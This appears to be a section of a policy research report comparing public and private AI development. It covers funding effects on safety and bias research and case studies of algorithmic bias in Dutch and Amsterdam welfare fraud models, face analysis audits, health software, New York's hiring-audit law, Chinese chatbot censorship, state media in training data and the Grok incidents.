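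Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting what a central project may do instead of adding more governments to it. The project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would then have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. One body would still decide whether a new model was safe enough to share, while customers could choose between companies with different approaches. This could reduce bias introduced in later training, but every company's version would inherit the flaws of the original model.

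### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom, who co-wrote both the race model and the paper on the unilateralist's curse, has since proposed an alternative to a state-run project. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that private companies should build AGI under government rules and let people and governments worldwide buy shares. He calls this "basically the status quo", with wider ownership and better protection for investors. A company might sell one-vote shares to anyone, and reserve shares with 10 or 1,000 votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI.

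He argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 for an American project, even if every American had an equal stake, and is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. Share ownership is therefore only slightly more equal, and most of the world's poor would have almost no influence under either arrangement.

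The proposal's best feature is that it might reduce hostility. A Chinese fund that owned part of the leading American company would lose less if that company won. In the race model, halving the hostility between two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's reduces the risk from 50% to zero. Real investments would achieve far less, and Bostrom accepts that they wouldn't be enough to make China give up its own projects today. Foreign shareholders might also get dividends but no access to the technology. Owning shares wouldn't have exempted them from the June 2026 order that kept Anthropic's most advanced models from foreign nationals.

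Wide ownership also doesn't necessarily spread control, as the special share held by Anthropic's co-founders shows. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several, so his plan could produce either a private monopoly or a race. Safety would depend mostly on the government's rules.

Some protections for investors could interfere with those rules. Bostrom wants the US government to promise not to nationalise the companies, and he suggests they keep some of their data centres and model weights abroad, so that an American seizure would fail. If one of those models escaped its developers' control, American officials would need another government's help to shut it down.

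## Does the source of funding change what researchers study?

One testable argument for public ownership is that private money draws researchers away from studying bias and catastrophic risk, and that public money would draw them back. Counts of published papers partly support this for bias but much less so for catastrophic risk, because companies produce much of the most influential safety research. Public money can also push researchers away from studying bias, as the US government showed in 2025.

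### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They searched titles and abstracts in a research database for terms such as "language model" or "transformer", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

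To find the work on safety and reliability, they first kept papers that mentioned words like "bias", "risk" or "alignment", which roughly halved the list. A language model then checked the titles and abstracts, narrowed the list to 1,178 papers, and sorted them into eight categories, including ethics and bias, testing and evaluation, and alignment. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

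Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Their lead is probably larger than these counts show, because the data omit citations of an OpenAI alignment paper that other researchers have cited about 13,000 times.

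These figures conflict with the simple view that companies neglect safety because it is unprofitable. Some alignment research is profitable, since a model that does what people intend is also a better product. Strauss and colleagues also point to a philosophy concerned with existential risk, which influenced research at the companies and later at some universities. If people who already feared a catastrophe chose to work at these companies, the companies' safety research may reflect those people's concerns more than the effect of private funding.

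By contrast, the paper's summary states that only academics now study ethics and bias, but its results section claims only that the subject is "far more prominent" in academic work. The weaker claim is safer. Companies may also study bias without publishing what they find. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep results from competitors.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for eight areas that they consider high-stakes. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. The table shows the number of papers in each area, with the share of each group's total output in brackets.

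| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
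| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Relative to their output, universities published almost three times as much as companies on misinformation, while companies published twice as much on accuracy. This roughly fits the economic argument, since invented facts annoy customers while misinformation often harms other people. But the two groups hardly differed on hiring and persuasion, so freedom from the profit motive didn't lead academics to fill those gaps.

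The true shares are probably higher for both groups because the search was narrow. It identified medical papers by words like "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper on diagnosing patients. None of the eight high-stakes areas covers catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens or loss of human control, so the 4% figure isn't evidence that companies neglect them.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) is a better source on gaps in catastrophic risk research. Delaney and Guest sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and examined the companies' incentives to pursue each kind of work. They identified three neglected areas: building deliberately misaligned models to study, the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and designing systems that are safe from the start, for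 example with formal proofs. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, so companies sometimes study a subject even when the commercial incentive is weak.

### Papers with company funding

Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by the authors' employers, but many academics also receive money from companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 83 AI professors whose funding they could determine, 48 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (also 58%) had received such funding. The funding of many others remained unknown, so the true shares could be quite different.

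In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed expected companies' growing presence at academic conferences to pull the whole field toward the companies' interests. They describe a debate at a leading AI conference that year about whether academics should focus on problems of no immediate interest to industry.

A larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025), used the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies about 51%. The rest named no funder. Companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

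In a study by Gnewuch and Ruas, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none. The twofold difference between company and public or non-profit funding is more reliable than the study's headline finding that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of publicly funded ones. Gnewuch and Ruas calculated those percentages by dividing each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) by the number of papers in the group. Because there were five times as many publicly funded papers, a publicly funded paper needed 893 citations to count as high-impact, while a company-funded one needed 570.

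The type of funding is a weak predictor of how often a paper is cited. Its correlation with citations is 0.133, so it accounts for about 1.8% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not 13.3% as they state.

The finding on insularity is weaker than the title suggests. Company-funded papers gave other company-funded papers a share of their citations that was about two percentage points above the average across the three groups. By the same measure, the gap was larger for publicly funded papers citing each other, and for unfunded papers citing each other. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than publicly funded papers did, but only by about seven weeks on average.

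The groups also studied similar topics. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers and 75% in publicly funded ones, which leaned a little more toward theory. Gnewuch and Ruas didn't count papers on safety or bias, so their study can't show whether company money draws researchers away from either. It does suggest that work with company funding gets more attention, perhaps partly because companies release software that other researchers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch.

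### Cause or selection

Neither of the two main studies shows that money changes what researchers work on, because companies may fund people who already share their interests. Suppose 50 researchers study whether chatbots are accurate and another 50 study whether they are biased. A company funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and nobody changes subject. Of the researchers with company money, 80% work on accuracy, compared with 20% of the others. Someone who counted their papers might wrongly conclude that the money had drawn people away from studying bias.

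Selection can still change a field over time. If each grant pays for two students who take up their supervisor's subject, the company adds 80 people to accuracy research and 20 to research on bias. The field started evenly divided, and now 65% of it works on accuracy.

The tobacco industry similarly funded legitimate research to divert attention from smoking. *Diversion Research* (Bramoullé, Figuières and Preti, 2025) reports that the industry spent $355 million between 1954 and 1998 on more than 1,900 projects, covering subjects such as the roles of heredity and nutrition in cancer. The paper's mathematical model shows that a company can have strong reasons to fund such research even when the research is unbiased.

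Research on social media is a closer parallel to AI. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies that blame users to studies that blame the product, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the money changed what anyone studied.

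Company money may also give researchers more freedom. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study which found that academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel questions. But companies may choose to fund the most productive academics, so the funding may not explain the difference.

A lottery would show whether funding changes what researchers study or goes to those already interested in the funded topics. A funder would choose winners at random from a pool of equally good applicants, and a few years later someone would compare their topics with the losers'. Because the choice was random, the two groups would have started with similar interests, so any large difference would be due to the funding. The comparison would miss researchers who changed their topic in order to apply.

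### What happens when funding suddenly changes

Without a lottery to assign funding at random, the next best evidence comes from sudden changes in funding unrelated to any one scientist's interests. Economists have studied several such changes, though not in AI.

Xia (2024) compared scientists in counties that won a large industrial plant with scientists in counties that narrowly lost one. The new plants shifted the direction of nearby research without reducing its quantity or quality. The shift happened only where the plants funded research or employed highly skilled people, which suggests that company money, or close contact with a company's experts, changes what scientists study.

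In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues found that researchers at 22 universities published less and patented more after large, temporary cuts to federal funding in their narrow fields. In an earlier paper, *The Color of Money*, the same team found that private money replaced the lost federal money, and concluded that private funders' wish to own the results matters a great deal. If the same is true of AI safety, a shift from public to private money could slow the spread of useful methods even if no researcher changed topic, because a company can stop competitors from using a technique it has patented.

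Public funding also changes what researchers study. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who received US government grants for clean energy with similar scientists who didn't. The funded scientists' later work moved closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for a programme designed to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for general calls that let scientists propose their own topics. This is weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because scientists who were already planning to move into clean energy may have been more likely to apply.

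A similar study of AI could look at what happens when a company suddenly ends an academic grant programme. If the researchers who had depended on it then published more on bias, while similar researchers didn't, that would be good evidence that the company's funding had discouraged them from working on it.

### When a government turns against research on bias

In early 2025, US agencies began screening research grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, denied having a list of words to avoid. But NSF (2025) confirmed that it was ending awards on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, among other subjects. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) valued about 430 cancelled grants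 at $328 million. Some were for detecting deepfakes or advancing AI. A federal court later made NSF reinstate some of the awards it had ended.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines how economists responded, using 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. It compares American universities that depend heavily on federal money with those that depend on it less. At the more dependent universities, the share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the others.

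About half of the fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so economists were changing their topics and not just their wording. Papers that acknowledged no federal money also contributed to the fall. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains this better than cancelled grants do.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In February 2026, Rohner and colleagues reported a fall of 7.5 points, using fewer papers and a different measure of dependence. In the newer version, the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant if they classify economists only by their own university and ignore where their co-authors work.

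The Marginal Revolution blog post *A natural experiment in economics* (2026) offers another interpretation. It accepts that political pressure played some part, but attributes much of the change to "removing incentives for pandering". On this view, some economists may have written about gender or race because they thought funders would like it. If so, federal money was already steering research before 2025, but in the opposite direction. Both interpretations imply that academics who depend on public money pay attention to what the government wants.

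Economists aren't AI researchers, but the flagged words include "bias," which a computer scientist who tests hiring software for discrimination can hardly avoid using. A company that dislikes such research can decline to fund it, while a government can affect hundreds of universities at once.

### How much public money there is

Public programmes for AI research mostly provide computing time, because companies own most of the large machines. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Government Executive (2026), it is becoming a permanent programme. Bruch (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has awarded a centre in San Diego $35 million over five years to run it. The award covers coordination, training and support, but not the computing that NAIRR's partners supply.

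In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), although it expects overall federal research funding to decline in 2027. In August NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional computing hubs. Much of this money will help scientists use AI rather than study whether it is biased or dangerous.

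The European Union and its member states planned to put about €10 billion into public supercomputers and "AI factories" between 2021 and 2027. The factories give researchers and companies computing time and expert help. The EU had chosen 19 of them by October 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public research computer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using roughly 300 times as many similar chips at the end of that year.

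Grants specifically for safety research are much smaller. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping advanced AI under human control, began in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026. Its funding is partly private. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers, and OpenAI later contributed about £5.6 million.

xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion as of March 2025, makes a useful yardstick. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost of leading AI supercomputers was doubling roughly every year, so the comparison probably flatters the public programmes.

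| Public programme | Money | Compared with Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | 0.5% |
| NSF's state and regional hubs | $100 million | 1.4% |
| Isambard-AI | about £225 million | about 4% |
| EU supercomputers and AI factories | about €10 billion over seven years | about 160% |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | about 0.5% |

The gap matters more for catastrophic risk than for bias. A graduate student can use altered CVs to test a commercial model for bias for very little money. But none of these programmes, except perhaps the European one, could train a frontier model to study its dangers, and studying a company's model requires the company's permission as well as money.

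But much safety research needs people more than chips. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, £27 million pays for 180 years of work, which is a lot in a small field. If AI researchers respond to grants as energy scientists did, targeted programmes like the Alignment Project should draw more newcomers to safety than general offers of computing time. Targeted programmes could also work for research on bias, although a government that wanted to stop that research could easily cancel them.

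## Are government systems less biased than commercial ones?

Governments use software to decide whom to investigate for fraud, and companies use it to decide whom to interview or treat. Both have run badly biased systems. The best-documented cases don't support the hope among supporters of public ownership that accountability to voters makes government software treat social groups more equally than commercial software does. The clearest improvements came after outsiders measured the results for each group separately.

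These cases can show how bias arises and what has reduced it, but not which sector has more of it, because they are not a random sample. Journalists and researchers look where they already suspect a problem, and the worst findings become famous. Many countries also require public bodies, but not companies, to answer requests for documents, so bias in government may be easier to discover.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

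The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. In 2013 the tax office, which pays the benefit, began to use a "risk classification model" to estimate how likely each application was to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship got higher risk scores. The model kept adjusting itself as it processed more cases. When a score was high, the office suspended the payments and a civil servant investigated, but the civil servant couldn't see what had produced the score.

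The office could demand back all the benefits that parents had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a mistake as small as a missing signature. If parents labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some parents lost their jobs or homes as a result of the demands.

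The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. In 2014, the tax office selected parents of foreign descent for further checks eight times as often as parents of Dutch descent, and reported them for intent or gross negligence seven times as often, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). These ratios don't show how much of the gap came from the citizenship question, because the two groups may also have differed in income and other inputs. The institute still thought the evidence was strong enough to require the tax office to prove, in each case, that it hadn't discriminated.

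The number of victims is uncertain. The usual estimate is tens of thousands, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found at least 20,000 compensated parents weren't victims. That wouldn't change the institute's ratios, which are based on benefit applications, not compensation claims.

The tax office had no shareholders, but it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. This gave it a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true, and innocent parents bore the cost. Supporters of public ownership blame the profit motive for this same kind of externality.

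Voters and regulators eventually held the government to account. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, nearly eight years after the model was introduced. The privacy regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million for processing applicants' dual nationality in a way it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as quoted in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. It fined the office another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). But a fine probably deters a tax office less than a company, because the money only moves from one part of the state to another.

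Dutch agencies still profile citizens. In May 2026 a state commission created partly in response to the scandal called for a halt until safeguards were in place, as NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports. Later that month, DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reported that a test for discrimination would remain optional.

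### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare department wanted to avoid another scandal when it began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Normally a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check would replace the caseworker's first look, send fewer people to the investigators and choose them more accurately.

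Amsterdam took many precautions with its welfare model, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

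A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, so the city went ahead.

The designers chose to define a fair model as one that wrongly flagged the same share of each group's applicants for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first model that show bias in opposite directions under different definitions. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. By the city's definition, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, who were about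 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But about 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure the model was biased against the Dutch.

Both measures are reasonable, but they conflict because the share of applications that needed investigation differed between the two groups (in these data, about 47% for the Dutch and 60% for the others). When those shares differ, a model that makes mistakes can't satisfy every definition of fairness, whether a city or a company uses it. The shares themselves may also be wrong, since they depend on the judgement of city staff.

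To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. A case with serious errors counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases without serious errors, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and characteristics that were more common among non-Western applicants. In tests, the gap between nationalities almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between parents and people without children grew.

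From June to August 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Stage | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in live use | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

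The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The cutoff for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff would have prevented the extra flags.

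The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (an invented figure), a rate 22% higher would mean it wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

The project team wanted another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found "enormous bias" very difficult to justify. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to caseworkers, though its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' biases.

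Amsterdam's precautions didn't produce a fair system, but the city measured the bias and ended live use after three months. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. All three are public bodies, so public ownership can't explain why only Amsterdam measured bias.

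### Audits of commercial systems

The best evidence that outside scrutiny can reduce bias comes from commercial face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three systems mislabeled fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21 to 35% of darker-skinned women.

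In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not audited | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not audited | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved by 18 to 30 percentage points in a little over a year, and all three did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that publicity made a difference, although nobody had measured the newcomers in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The audited companies could also have tuned their software to photographs like those in the test. IBM's remaining error rate was not much lower than Kairos's, so publicity didn't work equally well for every company.

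The US government has run much larger tests of face recognition, the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, based on over 18 million photographs from government files. Many algorithms were 10 to 100 times as likely to wrongly match two different people if those people were Black or Asian rather than white. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters a lot. In searches of large databases, the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate, so developers can sometimes reduce bias without giving up accuracy.

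NIST names the developers and repeats its tests, so a police force or an airport can choose software with a smaller gap. But without a comparison group of untested companies, it is hard to say how much the tests have reduced bias. Public testing also depends on the government's willingness to publish the results. In June 2026, a Republican senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, to stop publishing its findings (Budd, 2026).

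Commercial health software can be biased even when it doesn't use race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used American program that selected patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The program predicted costs fairly well for both groups, so it underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

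Black patients whose scores were just high enough for them to be automatically put forward for extra care had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer checked the finding on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost and reduced the bias by 84% in tests. The commercial interest in costs helps explain the mistake, but public agencies care about costs too, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that some have used similar software. The correction required researchers with access to data on patients' actual illnesses, because an outsider who checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

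### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires bias audits of certain software that private employers and city agencies use in hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of how employers responded, calls it the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer has to publish the ratios and tell applicants about the software, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software.

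Of the 391 employers that *Null Compliance* (2024) examined, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to software that plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with bad audit results can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders have little chance of proving otherwise.

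In December 2025, the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain, staff sent 3 of 12 calls to the right place.

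Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so the lack of complaints doesn't show that they were satisfied. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. But the city also falls short on openness about its own AI tools. State auditors criticised it in August 2026 for relying on its agencies to report the tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

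For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test, used the same photographs for all of them and published the results side by side. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether to have an audit and hires the auditor, and few people ever see the result.

### Political slant in Chinese models

A model can treat all ethnic groups equally and still favour a government. China is the clearest case of a state imposing its views on AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public.

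Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also made more serious mistakes. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

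Pan and Xu considered whether the refusals might reflect Chinese training data rather than censorship. If so, the Chinese models should have been much more willing to answer in English, but the language of the question mattered far less than the model's country of origin. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the 2023 rules, refused least often, though with only one such model this could be a coincidence. The rules are still the most likely explanation for the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove it.

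These results support Sacks's fear that governments would slant AI, but not his focus on government ownership, because DeepSeek is largely private and the Chinese state influences its answers through regulation.

### How state media reach American models

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, because developers train them on internet text, which can include state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large public collection of Chinese web text with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from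 known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

To see whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on different kinds of Chinese documents. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

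The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, who didn't know which answer was which, rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 other countries, models' answers also tended to be more favourable to a government in its own language if the country had little press freedom.

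The last comparison could reflect other differences between countries, and people who write in Chinese may have more favourable views of China. But the comparison and the training experiment together make a good case that state media have some effect. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on newer models and got similar results. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of the nine models he compared, in both English and Chinese.

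The problem may be worse in small languages. State media make up 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Developers can filter this text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European model did so with Russian propaganda. But developers then have to decide what counts as propaganda, and a public developer might be reluctant to apply that label to its own government's statements.

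### The "woke AI" order and Grok

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Companies may still sell other models to everyone else, but training a separate version for the government is expensive, so the order could affect what ordinary users read.

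Neutral models would be good, but officials appointed by one party judge what is neutral, and the order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the other party tends to support. A later president could use the same purchasing power to favour the opposite views. The order lets companies show compliance by disclosing information such as a model's instructions and test results. If agencies published this information, it would help outsiders find slant of any kind.

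Two incidents that year showed that a private company can do as badly without any government order. In May, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish those instructions from then on. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Users also noticed that a new version looked up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. xAI apologised for the Hitler posts and changed the instructions.

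Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X, so thousands of people saw its Hitler posts within hours. A subtle slant in private conversations could last much longer. The posts didn't seem to trouble the US government much. Within a week, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

### Ownership, scrutiny or appeal

Outside scrutiny explains these cases of bias against social groups better than ownership does. Face analysis companies improved their systems after researchers published the error rates, and a health software company changed its formula after researchers compared its scores with patients' illnesses. The Dutch tax office hid its model from parents, journalists and members of parliament, and the first detailed comparison of how it treated people of different descent appeared only in 2022.

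Scrutiny works only if the results have consequences. Microsoft could lose customers and Groot Wassink could lose his council's support, but a New York employer that published no audit had little to fear. Scrutiny also requires access, which is hardest to get when a public agency buys its software from a company. GIJN recounts that a contractor that had worked on Denmark's welfare algorithms refused to discuss its contracts, citing confidentiality.

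The right to appeal helps in a different way, by correcting wrong decisions after they are made. Dutch parents would have been far better off with an explanation and a quick appeal, even if the model had stayed the same. But appeals can greatly reduce the damage from bias while making the remaining inequality worse. Suppose a welfare system wrongly flags 100 out of 1,000 people in one group and 200 out of 1,000 in another. If appeals correct 90% of these mistakes, 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second suffer lasting harm, so the second group is still harmed twice as often. If the second group's appeals succeed only 70% of the time, perhaps because its members don't speak the language well, 60 of them suffer lasting harm, six times as many as in the first group.

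Appeals matter most where people have no alternative. Someone who distrusts Grok can use another chatbot, but a parent can't choose another tax office. This is a reason to hold government systems to a higher standard, and for doing the same with private systems that most employers or hospitals use.

Political slant is harder to correct when the state demands it. xAI could fix Grok's instructions within days of the public outcry. Pan and Xu can publish DeepSeek's refusal rate, but DeepSeek can't answer the refused questions frankly in China without breaking the law. If Chinese users switch to another approved chatbot, it has to follow the same rules.

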